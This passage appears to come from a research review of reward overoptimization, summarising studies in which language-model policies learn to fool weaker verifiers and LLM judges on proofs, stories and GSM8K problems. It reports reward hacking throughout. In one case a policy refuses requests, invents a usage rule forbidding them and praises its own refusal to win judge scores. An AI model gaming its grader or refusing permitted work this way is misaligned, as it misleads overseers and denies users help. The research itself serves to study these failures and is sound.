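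The better verifier, GPT-4o, also rejected more wrong answers than Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank as the policy improved. On natural-language reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of the strongest policy's errors than GPT-4o did. The equation for overoptimization given earlier adds the effects of grader and policy, so it can't represent this shrinking advantage. The simplest form of the gap account, in which only the difference in skill matters, also has trouble explaining it.

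In Kong and colleagues' study of eleven models, those that were better at writing proofs also tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones (correlation 0.78). Proof-writing ability correlated only weakly (0.21) with a grading score that also counts valid proofs. GPT-5.5 caught many errors but also rejected valid proofs over trivial omissions. The correlations are based on only 91 proofs of 31 problems.

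A small verifier may also have more skill than it normally uses, as the primes example suggests. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters on Olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. The open models came within about 10 percentage points of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in overall accuracy, though they accepted flawed proofs more often. Combining the verdicts from twelve prompts, many of them aimed at particular kinds of mistake, raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models. The study did not vary the strength of the policy that wrote the proofs, so it's unclear whether such prompts help as much with proofs from a stronger one.

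Repeating the same check is less promising. Suppose a verifier has a 50% chance of accepting any wrong answer on each check. If an answer must pass three independent checks, only 12.5% of wrong answers get through. But if the verifier always accepts half of the wrong answers and always rejects the other half, three checks still let 50% through. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) develops a theory of this difference and argues that developers must measure false acceptances on the policy's own errors. A verifier that rejects most of a weaker model's wrong answers may consistently accept many of a stronger model's.

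### Models grading their own solutions

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent Olympiad-level problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, and judged 58% of the steps correct. On all but a few problems, when each model graded its own solutions, it graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the policy.

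A verifier can easily outscore the policy in this comparison. One that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the correct steps, so its score would equal the policy's. Any verifier that catches some errors without rejecting many correct steps will score higher. Across all three models' solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97.5% of the correct steps and rejected 43.7% of the wrong ones. It therefore agreed with the experts on about 75% of steps, well above the 58% it would have scored by approving everything, while missing more than half of the errors. Self-grading also pairs each policy with a verifier of equal strength, so it does not test a weaker one.

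On the same benchmark, GPT-5 rejected 79% of the wrong steps, while Llama-3.3-70B rejected only 10% and Qwen2.5-72B only 15%. But gpt-oss-20B, which is much smaller than the Llama and Qwen models and reasons before answering, rejected 57%. A grader can therefore be much smaller than the policy and still catch many of the policy's errors, if it is good at mathematics.

Pandit and colleagues also found that all three verifiers caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three policies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 got more solutions fully correct. As in Zhou and colleagues' grid, stronger policies' errors were generally harder to catch, but a policy's strength does not fully determine how detectable its errors are.

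### Fewer errors, each harder to catch

A stronger policy also makes fewer mistakes, which works in the grader's favor. Let s be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

wrong share of accepted answers = (1 − s)f / [(1 − s)f + st]

The example below takes its false-positive rates from Qwen2.5-72B's grading of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The other rates are invented, and each policy gives 1,000 answers.

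| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 400 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 100 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 32% | 83% |
| Correct answers accepted | 320 | 855 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 192 | 83 |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 37.5% | 8.8% |

The grader is 2.6 times as likely to accept a wrong answer from the strong policy as one from the weak policy, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls by three quarters. This drop depends on the strong policy's higher accuracy. With the same acceptance rates, the share would fall only if the strong policy got more than about 59% of its answers right. At 50%, the share would rise to 47%.

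Experimental results suggest that the share of errors among the answers a grader accepts usually falls as the policy gets stronger. On one group of mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o reduced Gemma2-27B's accuracy lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points. Across each full subject area, filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of policies, so the stronger policy stayed ahead.

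But a low share of wrong answers does not mean that the grader improves accuracy much. Lu and colleagues measure a verifier's contribution by subtracting the policy's accuracy from the accuracy of its accepted answers. In the example, that is 22.5 percentage points for the weak policy and just over 1 point for the strong one. This gap matters even more if the verdicts serve as a reward (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). A correct answer from the weak policy then receives on average 0.48 more than a wrong one (0.80 − 0.32), compared with only 0.12 more for the strong policy. Training would therefore reward the strong policy much less for being correct, and a feature that raises acceptance without making answers correct could more easily outweigh that reward.

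### From fixed answers to training

None of the policies in these grids was trained against its verifier, so the false-positive rates describe only where training would start. Overoptimization depends on how those rates change as the policy learns which wrong answers earn credit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies this with verifiers built to make systematic mistakes, such as accepting any answer whose length falls within a certain range. In most runs with this flaw, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3, but in some it climbed to about 0.5. The rise was greatest when the range was close to the length the policy's answers would have reached anyway. How easily a policy runs into a flaw can therefore matter as much as how many wrong answers the verifier accepts at the start.

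Similar problems can arise without any change to the policy's weights. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a verifier can be reliable on isolated answers and still accumulate false acceptances when a policy revises its answers in response to the verdicts.

A stronger policy might exploit a verifier more during training because it finds flaws faster, or less because it can earn more reward by answering correctly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that the share of genuine false positives fell slightly during training in two of three model families. The paper describes this as consistent with dilution, since more answers passed overall, and finds no evidence that the policies learned to avoid false positives. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) compares policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and finds a hint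 that a verifier's mistakes are more correlated for the stronger policy. The paper calls this result only suggestive because it tested one pair of models and ran only the larger one in a compressed form.

In the *Rubric Dropout* runs, GPT-4o mini was about equally lenient with all three policy sizes. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that stronger models make errors that weaker graders miss. Either these policies' errors were about equally convincing from the start, or training against the verifier made them so.

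## Judges and writers of several sizes: the 2026 creative-writing study

All three policies in *Rubric Dropout* were trained against the same verifier. Raychev and colleagues also varied the size of the judge, using five judge sizes and four policy sizes. The policies wrote short stories, which have no answer key, so a larger judge's scores served as the gold standard.

### How the judges and policies learned

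The gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. The team trained it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the story with more votes. Both stories in a pair were written for the same prompt. It picked correctly on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. It then labeled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and smaller judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned from those labels.

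The study used two kinds of smaller judge. An Answer-Only judge reads two stories and immediately outputs A or B. It was trained to imitate the gold judge's verdicts. A Thinking judge writes out its reasoning first, and was trained through GRPO with a reward whenever its verdict matched the gold judge's. At every size, Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than Answer-Only judges did. The two kinds differ in both training method and output format, so either could explain a difference between the policies trained with them.

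The policies were also Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The team trained them with online DPO, and at every step each policy wrote two new stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared every pair twice, once in each order, and the team discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. The main runs lasted about 460 steps.

The team took a snapshot of the policy's writing every ten steps. The gold judge's pairwise comparisons gave each snapshot an Elo rating, on the scale used in chess. A snapshot rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their comparisons, and one rated 300 points above should win 85%.

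The training judge's verdicts gave a second set of ratings on a different scale from the gold ratings, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful proxy–gold gap. Overoptimization was still visible in the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a Thinking judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

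### Eight combinations in the shape of a cross

Five judge sizes and four policy sizes allow 20 combinations. The team ran eight of them, once with each kind of judge. The table gives the ratio of judge size to policy size for those eight and a dash for the rest. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Policy size | Judge 0.6 | Judge 1.7 | Judge 4 | Judge 8 | Judge 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | – | – | 6.7 | – | – |
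| 1.7 | – | – | 2.4 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | – | – | 0.5 | – | – |

The row for the 4-billion-parameter policy shows the effect of judge size, and the column for the 4-billion-parameter judge shows the effect of policy size. The design cannot test for a threshold, because the study never trained the 8-billion-parameter policy with a judge larger than 4 billion.

### When the gold rating peaked

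The next table lists, in order of ratio, the combinations for which the paper reports when the peak occurred. The top-five average is the mean of a run's five highest gold ratings, so a single lucky snapshot affects it less than it affects the peak. The ratings in the table come from one fit to all the runs, so they can be compared with one another but not with the 803 and 501 above.

| Ratio | Policy | Judge | Peak step, Answer-Only | Peak step, Thinking | Top-five average, Answer-Only | Top-five average, Thinking |
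|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 450 | about 130 | 1,645 | 1,402 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 420 | about 320 | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 460 | 460 | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 2.4 | 1.7 | 4 | not listed | near the end | not listed | not listed |
| 3.5 | 4 | 14 | 430 | 440 | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 6.7 | 0.6 | 4 | not listed | near the end | not listed | not listed |

The Thinking results look much as the ratio reading predicts. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, halving the judge from 8 billion to 4 billion parameters moved the peak from step 460 to about step 320. Doubling the policy to 8 billion then moved it to about step 130. Only the first shift is consistent with the absolute-size reading. A threshold at equal sizes also fits poorly, because the 4-billion policy was no larger than its judge and still peaked well before the 1.7-billion policy did. The threshold could be at a somewhat higher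 ratio, though. The recorded runs stop near step 460, so the peaks recorded there may actually come later.

The ratings are noisy. In a run with an untrained 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the policy's gold rating jumped from 414 to 542 within ten steps, so the difference between a peak at step 430 and one at step 460 means little. Noise is less likely to explain the difference between a peak at step 130 and one at the end of the run, but each combination was run only once, and a second run might have peaked at a different step.

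Under Answer-Only judges, larger policies showed no sign of peaking earlier. The 8-billion policy was still improving at step 450, and larger policies reached higher gold ratings throughout the range. Policies lost an average of 60 points from their peaks to their last snapshots under Answer-Only judges, compared with 130 under Thinking judges. Both series used the same sizes, so size alone cannot explain why only one shows a policy effect.

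One possible explanation is that the main Answer-Only runs were too short to move the policies far enough for overoptimization to appear. With an Answer-Only judge, the team also tried different values of β, the DPO setting that limits how far a policy moves from its starting point. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002, which loosens the limit, raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so moving further was still improving the stories. If the main runs did stop too early, they are only weak evidence against the ratio reading.

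### Training steps and KL distance

The same number of steps can move one policy much further from its starting point than another, so the peaks at steps 130 and 320 don't necessarily contradict the 2022 OpenAI experiment, in which policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL distance.

Gao and colleagues observed that without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The story-writing policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at step 130, and the one with 4 billion peaked at step 320. If both had followed the same curve, the larger policy would have peaked at about 17% of the smaller one's KL distance, since (130/320)² ≈ 0.17. For both to have peaked at the same distance, the larger policy must have covered about six times the KL distance of the smaller one in the same number of steps, or about 2.5 times if KL distance grew in proportion to steps.

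Such a difference is possible because the team used one learning rate for all policy sizes, and weight changes of the same size can alter a larger network's output more. But in the 2022 experiment the larger policy moved less per step, so that result gives no reason to expect the difference.

The study supports an effect of policy size at equal numbers of steps, but leaves open whether the effect would remain at equal KL distances, because the surviving KL records are unreliable. For the β experiments, the analysis smoothed the KL values before saving them, and how the values for the main runs were processed is only partly known. Some recorded distances are negative, which is impossible for a true KL distance. Raychev and colleagues publish the records but decline to draw quantitative conclusions from them.

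The early peak matters under either reading to a developer who plans a run by its number of steps. The KL comparison is more useful for deciding between the two readings, because a policy may move faster without being better at exploiting its judge.

### Final quality does not depend on the ratio alone

Raychev and colleagues also fitted the top-five averages to the logarithms of policy size and judge size, with separate slopes for the two kinds of judge. The slopes below are in Elo points per doubling of size.

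| Kind of judge | Doubling the policy | Doubling the judge | Doubling both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-Only | 176 | 136 | 312 |
| Thinking | 119 | 116 | 235 |

Doubling the sizes of both the judge and the policy keeps their ratio the same, but in the fit it is associated with a gain of 312 or 235 points. That is equivalent to winning 86% or 79% of comparisons. If final quality depended only on the ratio, the gain would be zero and the policy slope would be negative, so larger policies would write worse stories under the same judge.

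However, the view that the ratio matters is about overoptimization, and a larger policy can write better stories even while it exploits its judge more. With a Thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy wrote better stories and also exploited the judge more, but the positive slope for policy size mostly reflects the better stories. An average of a run's five best snapshots leaves out any later collapse.

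The fit is only a rough summary. It explains 95% of the variation among 16 runs, but it uses six coefficients, and its typical error is 51 points. It also assumes that the effects of policy size and judge size are additive. One test of this assumption is to compare an 8B policy and 4B judge with a 4B policy and 8B judge. The slopes imply that the pair with the larger policy should be ahead by 40 points with Answer-Only judges and by 3 with Thinking judges. It was actually 132 points ahead with Answer-Only judges and 86 behind with Thinking judges.

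In the Thinking result, the 8-billion-parameter policy did worse than the additive fit implies, as the ratio reading would lead us to expect, but the Answer-Only result deviates by about as much in the other direction. The typical error is 51 points per run, so differences of this size between two runs are not surprising, and neither deviation is strong evidence.

### Similar ratios at different sizes

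The study includes two pairs of policy-judge combinations with similar ratios of judge size to policy size but different absolute sizes. The first pair is an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion judge (ratio 0.5) and a 4-billion policy with a 1.7-billion judge (0.43). The second is a 1.7-billion policy with a 4-billion judge (2.4) and a 4-billion policy with an 8-billion judge (2). If the ratio is what matters, the two combinations in each pair should overoptimize by similar amounts.

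Under Thinking judges, both runs in the second pair peaked near the end. This agrees with the ratio reading, but it is weak evidence because any two runs that peak after step 460 would look alike. The first pair would be more informative, but the paper does not list the peak step or top-five average for the 4-billion policy with the 1.7-billion judge. The 8-billion policy in that pair peaked around step 130, so the ratio reading predicts that the 4-billion policy peaked at about the same time or slightly earlier.

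The study lists the Answer-Only run's lead over the matching Thinking run for every combination. The top-five leads were 243 and 159 points in the first pair and 94 and 25 in the second. The uncertainty ranges overlap within each pair, so these figures are compatible with a dependence on the ratio. But the lead shows no such dependence across all eight combinations. It was 24 points at a ratio of 0.15, 243 at 0.5, 25 at 2 and 193 at 3.5.

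Making the judge larger than the policy still improved results. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, enlarging the Answer-Only judge from 4 to 8 and then 14 billion parameters raised the top-five average from 1,467 to 1,513 and then 1,630. Among the Thinking judges, the 8-billion one did best, and the 14-billion one beat the 4-billion one. So a developer can't assume that a judge is good enough once it matches the policy's size. This result doesn't distinguish between the readings, because it would be expected under all of them, including the threshold version.

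### A less accurate judge that trained a better policy

Judges of the same size can differ greatly in usefulness. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's agreement with the gold judge on human-written stories rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. But the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version, according to the gold judge.

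This side experiment would be weak evidence alone, because the accuracy difference is small and it used fewer prompts than the main runs, but the main runs support the same conclusion. Thinking judges were more accurate at every size, yet policies trained with Answer-Only judges reached higher peaks in seven of eight combinations. The exception was the 0.6-billion-parameter policy, which peaked at 1,048 with a Thinking judge and 1,013 with an Answer-Only one.

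*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes a related problem with numerical reward models. When a perfectly accurate reward model gave nearly equal scores to all of a policy's answers, it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models whose scores varied more. That explanation does not directly apply to the story experiment, where the judge only picks a winner and the strength of its preference has no effect.

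A different explanation starts from the DPO loss. Let Δ be how much training has increased the log-probability of the better story relative to the worse one. The loss is −log σ(βΔ) if the judge picks the better story and −log σ(−βΔ) if it picks the worse one. Subtracting the gradient of the first loss from that of the second leaves

β∇Δ

How much the error changes the update, and in which direction, therefore depends on the pair of stories. Suppose two judges are each wrong about 20% of pairs. One makes scattered mistakes, which push the policy in many directions and largely cancel. The other's mistakes all favor stories that begin with a certain line, so they add up and the policy learns to begin every story that way. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these judges, and if it is measured on human-written stories, the opening line may not appear in them at all. Raychev and colleagues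 offer this only as a possible mechanism, because they lack the data to measure it.

### A gold judge that resembles some of the judges it tests

The gold judge was also an Answer-Only Qwen3 model. Raychev and colleagues suggest that on stories unlike those in their training data, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from. If so, an Answer-Only judge and the gold judge could make the same mistakes. In the run where the Answer-Only judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The gold judge still rated these stories above those from the matching Thinking run.

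*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking, using a gold judge that reasons before answering. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, and the training judges were smaller Qwen3 models, all applied to general user requests. Training judges that gave immediate scores led to severe overoptimization at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although larger ones generally delayed it. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving by the gold judge's scores, but only if the training judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, as those in the story experiment were, also led to overoptimization. In both studies, the judges that most resembled the gold judge appeared to train the best policies.

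The high gold scores in the second study were also misleading. A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters learned to refuse requests, invent a usage rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. The gold judge, roughly 15 times the size of the policy, gave these answers high scores even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The gold judge for the stories was only four times the size of the largest policy, so the rising gold ratings under Answer-Only judges do not rule out overoptimization.

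Raychev and colleagues ran a small check with a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It compared 80 pairs of stories by 4-billion-parameter policies. Each pair had one story from an Answer-Only run and one from a Thinking run, both taken at the peak. The Qwen3 judge picked the Answer-Only story in 42 pairs, too close to half to favor either kind of judge.

The gold ratings imply Answer-Only win rates of about 68% for the runs with 4-billion-parameter judges and 82% for those with 14-billion-parameter judges. The second judge preferred Answer-Only in 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%), respectively, and both implied rates lie outside the 95% intervals around these figures. The second judge's different instructions may explain some of the disagreement, but the gold judge probably overstated the Answer-Only advantage. The second judge compared only stories by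 4-billion-parameter policies, so the evidence for the 8-billion-parameter policy's early peak still comes from a single run and a single gold judge.

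## Two policies crossed with eight judges: the 2026 study on school mathematics

Unlike the story-writing study, Wang's mathematics experiment, published in October 2026, trained policies of two sizes against several of the same judges and repeated each combination two to four times. It tests whether the speed at which a policy learns to fool a judge depends on the judge alone (the judge account) or on the judge's lead over the policy (the gap account).

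### Judges without an answer key

The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on 2,000 worked solutions, the small policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the large one solved 61%.

The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo model families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and had to predict immediately whether the final answer was right. The reward was a number between 0 and 1 that rose with the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The policies trained with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps with no KL penalty, and the judges stayed fixed throughout.

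Four judges trained both policies: the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. Three others trained only the small policy, and one trained only the large policy. In total, the study covered 12 policy–judge pairs in 42 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction.

### Measuring how deeply a policy fools its judge

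Before training, Wang measured how well each judge told the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones. The measure was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Because the answers come from the policy, the same judge can have a different AUC for each policy.

Wang then set an acceptance threshold for each pair, so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers before training. If FPR is the false-positive rate at some point in training and FPR₀ is its starting value, the fooled fraction is

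h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The measure h is 0 when the judge accepts the same share of wrong answers as it did at the start, and 1 when it accepts all of them. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the small policy's wrong answers before training and about 86% late in training, so h was about 0.81.

Two further measures describe the course of a run. The onset is the first step at which h reaches a chosen level, 0.3 or 0.5, and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

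The capability gap compares the judge's AUC with the share of held-out problems that the policy solved before training:

capability gap = logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where logit(x) = log[x / (1 − x)]

For the small policy and the 3-billion Qwen judge, the AUC is 0.844 and the accuracy 0.33, so the gap is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. A larger gap means a larger advantage for the judge. But the gap compares judging, measured by AUC, with solving, measured by accuracy, so a gap of zero would not mean equal skill. The 1.5-billion Qwen judge and the large policy solve almost the same share of problems, 60.5% and 61%, yet their gap is 0.29. Wang recorded solving accuracy for only two judges and so could not use it for both judge and policy.

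With one policy, the accuracy term is constant, so AUC and the gap rank the judges in the same order. Only comparisons that involve both policies can distinguish the two accounts.

### Acceptance rose but accuracy did not

Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and then fall, but in Wang's runs, accuracy on held-out problems never clearly rose with greedy decoding, where the policy gives its most probable answer. The largest average gain for any pair was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error. It was the largest of more than 20 measurements, so chance alone could produce it.

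Meanwhile, the judges accepted more answers as training went on. The 3-billion Qwen judge accepted 57% of the small policy's held-out answers at the start and 91% by step 150. The small policy's accuracy ended where it began under the 7-billion Qwen judge, but fell to 9% under the 1.5-billion Qwen judge and to 2% under a 1-billion OLMo judge. Wang therefore describes the study as measuring how policies exploit errors that the judge makes from the start, rather than overoptimization in the 2022 sense.

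This distinction depends on how the policy produces its answers. During training, policies sample answers with some randomness, and the accuracy of these sampled answers did rise and then fall in 11 of the 12 pairs. For the large policy with the 3-billion Qwen judge, it rose from 51% to 74%. Wang attributes most of these rises to sharpening, in which the policy gives its most likely answer more consistently without finding better ones. On held-out problems at step 50, this pair's sampled accuracy had risen by 23 points, while its greedy accuracy had risen by only 3.5 points, a gain within the margin of error. A developer who measured only sampled answers would have seen what looked like ordinary overoptimization. Even then, the onset of fooling would not mark the turning point, because h reached 0.3 before sampled accuracy peaked in 33 of 42 runs.

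To test whether the judges caused the flat greedy accuracy, Wang repeated the training twice per policy with rewards based on the correct answers. The large policy's greedy accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its judges had limited its improvement. The small policy's rose by 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so this training recipe may have been unable to improve it with any grader. Comparing the two policies by how much their accuracy improved would therefore be misleading.

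Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had found a similar pattern on GSM8K. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy wrote answers with little reasoning, judged them itself, and trained on the verdicts. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Training that instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answer did not inflate the acceptance rate.

Chenyu Zhou also points out that acceptance can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, which makes stronger policies look less exploitative. The fooled fraction avoids this problem because it is measured only on wrong answers.

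The wrong answers that Wang's judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The large policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion Qwen judge scored the answer 0.82. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang and an AI agent read, the first error was a wrong plan in 127 and an arithmetic slip in 54. Arithmetic slips were about as common under the 7-billion Qwen judge (9 of 40) as under the 1.5-billion one (10 of 40), so bad arithmetic alone does not explain the weaker judge's problem.

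### Two comparisons chosen in advance

Wang picked two comparisons in which the smaller judge has the larger advantage over its policy. All the judges in the table are Qwen2.5 models, and sizes are in billions of parameters. The onsets are averages that account for runs that ended before reaching the level.

| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge size / policy size | Capability gap | Onset at 0.3 (step) | Onset at 0.5 (step) | Plateau |
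|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 3 | 6.3 | 2.40 | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5 | 7 | 4.9 | 1.49 | 45 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.76 | 14 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 23 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage was exploited sooner and more deeply. The gap account predicts that neither should happen. The policy facing that judge reached an h of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner in the first comparison and about 1.9 times sooner in the second.

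The first comparison also holds by KL distance, which matters because the conclusion from Wang's earliest runs depended on whether steps or KL was used. The small policy reached an h of 0.3 after moving 5.0 to 7.3 nats, and the large one after 13.5 to 15.8 nats, although only two of the large policy's four runs have a usable record. Wang specified only one of all these outcomes, the onset at 0.5, before running the second stage, and added the others after seeing results.

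The result does not seem to be an artifact of using AUC to measure the judge's skill. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives GSM8K scores of 73.2%, 86.7% and 91.6% for the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges. If these scores replace AUC, the gaps are about 2.6 and 1.9 in the first comparison and 1.7 and 1.4 in the second, so the order is the same. This check is rough because such scores depend on the prompt. Wang, for example, measured 60.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

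The comparisons are stronger evidence against a full gap effect than for the policy's size being irrelevant. In the second comparison, the judge doubles in size and the policy roughly triples. If the plateau depends on the logarithms of the two sizes, the result implies only that the policy's effect is less than about 60% as strong as the judge's.

The correlations across all 12 pairs also leave room for doubt. Wang used Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. The plateau correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and at −0.30 with the capability gap (−0.80 to 0.34). For the onset at 0.3, the correlations were 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and neither was clearly different from zero. AUC has the stronger correlation both times, but Wang states that 12 pairs are not enough to formally separate the two explanations. The difference between the two plateau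 correlations has an interval of −0.95 to 0.00, which is too narrow because the pairs share judges and policies.

### Changing only the policy or only the judge

The four judges that trained both policies allow a more direct test. In each row below, the judge stays the same and the policy becomes about three times larger.

| Judge | Plateau, small policy | Plateau, large policy | Change | Onset at 0.3, small policy | Onset at 0.3, large policy |
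|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.975 | 0.965 | −0.01 | 14 | 17 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.816 | 0.654 | −0.16 | 17 | 23 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.374 | 0.414 | +0.04 | 49 | 45 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.834 | 0.802 | −0.03 | 19 | 34 |

Moving from the small policy to the large one lowered the plateau by 0.04 on average and delayed the onset under three of the four judges, whereas the ratio hypothesis predicts a higher plateau and an earlier onset. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 7-billion-parameter one had a much larger effect, lowering the plateau from 0.98 to 0.37 for the small policy and from 0.97 to 0.41 for the large one.

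The row for the 1.5-billion judge is nearly useless for measuring the effect of policy size, because the small policy already fooled that judge almost completely. The other Qwen judges give clearer tests. The large policy with the 7-billion judge has a size ratio of 4.9. The small policy's plateaus were 0.98 at a ratio of 3.1 and 0.82 at a ratio of 6.3, so if only the ratio mattered, the large policy's plateau should be about 0.87. It was 0.41, close to the 0.37 that the absolute-size reading predicts from the small policy's result with the same judge. With the 3-billion judge, the large policy's plateau was 0.65, lower than both the ratio reading's prediction of at least 0.98 and the absolute-size reading's prediction of 0.82.

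The large policy also had no advantage on the 324 problems that both policies had always got wrong before training. Wang looked at these separately because a supporter of the gap account could object that the large policy had already solved the easier problems, so its wrong answers came from harder ones. The late fooled fraction was 0.98 for both policies under the 1.5-billion Qwen judge. It was 0.83 for the small policy and 0.66 for the large one under the 3-billion judge, and 0.37 and 0.34 under the 7-billion judge.

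AUC cannot explain this pattern. All four judges had a lower AUC on the large policy's answers, by 0.01 to 0.07, and accepted more of its wrong answers at the start, which agrees with the earlier finding that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. But the large policy did not go on to fool its judges more than the small policy did, although the lower AUCs would suggest that it should. For these four judges, knowing which judge a policy trained against is more useful for predicting how much the policy will fool it than knowing how well that judge graded the policy's initial answers.

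One result favors the gap account. Under the strong 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the large policy reached an h of 0.5 at about step 90, while three of the small policy's four runs never reached it. By Wang's preregistered main test, this counts as a policy effect. Wang rejects that conclusion because 0.5 is only slightly above the level at which both policies settled, so small fluctuations decide whether and when a run crosses it. At 0.3, the preregistered secondary threshold, the two policies' onsets were close.

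The automatic answer checker also overstated the large policy's success with this judge. It took the last number in an answer as the result, so it misread "240 oysters in 2 hours" as 2. In a sample of 50 answers that the judge had accepted and the checker had marked wrong, 12 were correct. Allowing for such errors lowers the large policy's plateau from 0.41 to 0.37, the same as the small policy's. These are good reasons to doubt the effect, but setting aside a registered test after seeing its result is still a weakness, and most developers would want to use a strong judge.

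Wang's judges all answered immediately, and the findings agree with the story-writing study's results for judges of that kind. In the story-writing study, the largest writer peaked early under judges that reason first, but Wang did not test such judges.

### A judge smaller than its policy

All the judges discussed so far were at least as large as their policies, but Kenton and colleagues warn about judges weaker than the policy. Wang therefore added one pair in which the large policy trained against a Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.39 times the policy's size.

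The 1.5-billion Qwen judge is the natural comparison because it is the same size as the large policy. The policy reached an h of 0.3 at step 18 with the smaller judge and step 17 with the larger one. It reached 0.5 at step 30 with the smaller judge and step 21 with the larger one, and the plateaus were 0.98 and 0.97. There is no sign that the policy gained an extra advantage by being larger than its judge.

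This result provides little evidence about weaker judges in general. The small judge solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, so it was about as good at mathematics as the policy. Its AUC was 0.702, slightly higher than the 1.5-billion judge's 0.677. It also came from a newer model family and used a different prompt format, either of which could have offset any disadvantage of its smaller size. Since the 1.5-billion judge's plateau was already 0.965, a weaker judge could have raised the plateau by at most 0.035. Wang had written before the runs that this pair could not distinguish between the two accounts.

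Training the small policy against the same 0.6-billion-parameter judge too would have tested more directly for a threshold effect. A same-family judge was the first choice, but the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an AUC of 0.581, below the 0.60 minimum Wang had set. That minimum keeps nearly useless judges out of the experiment, but it also excludes some of the weak judges that the gap account is about.

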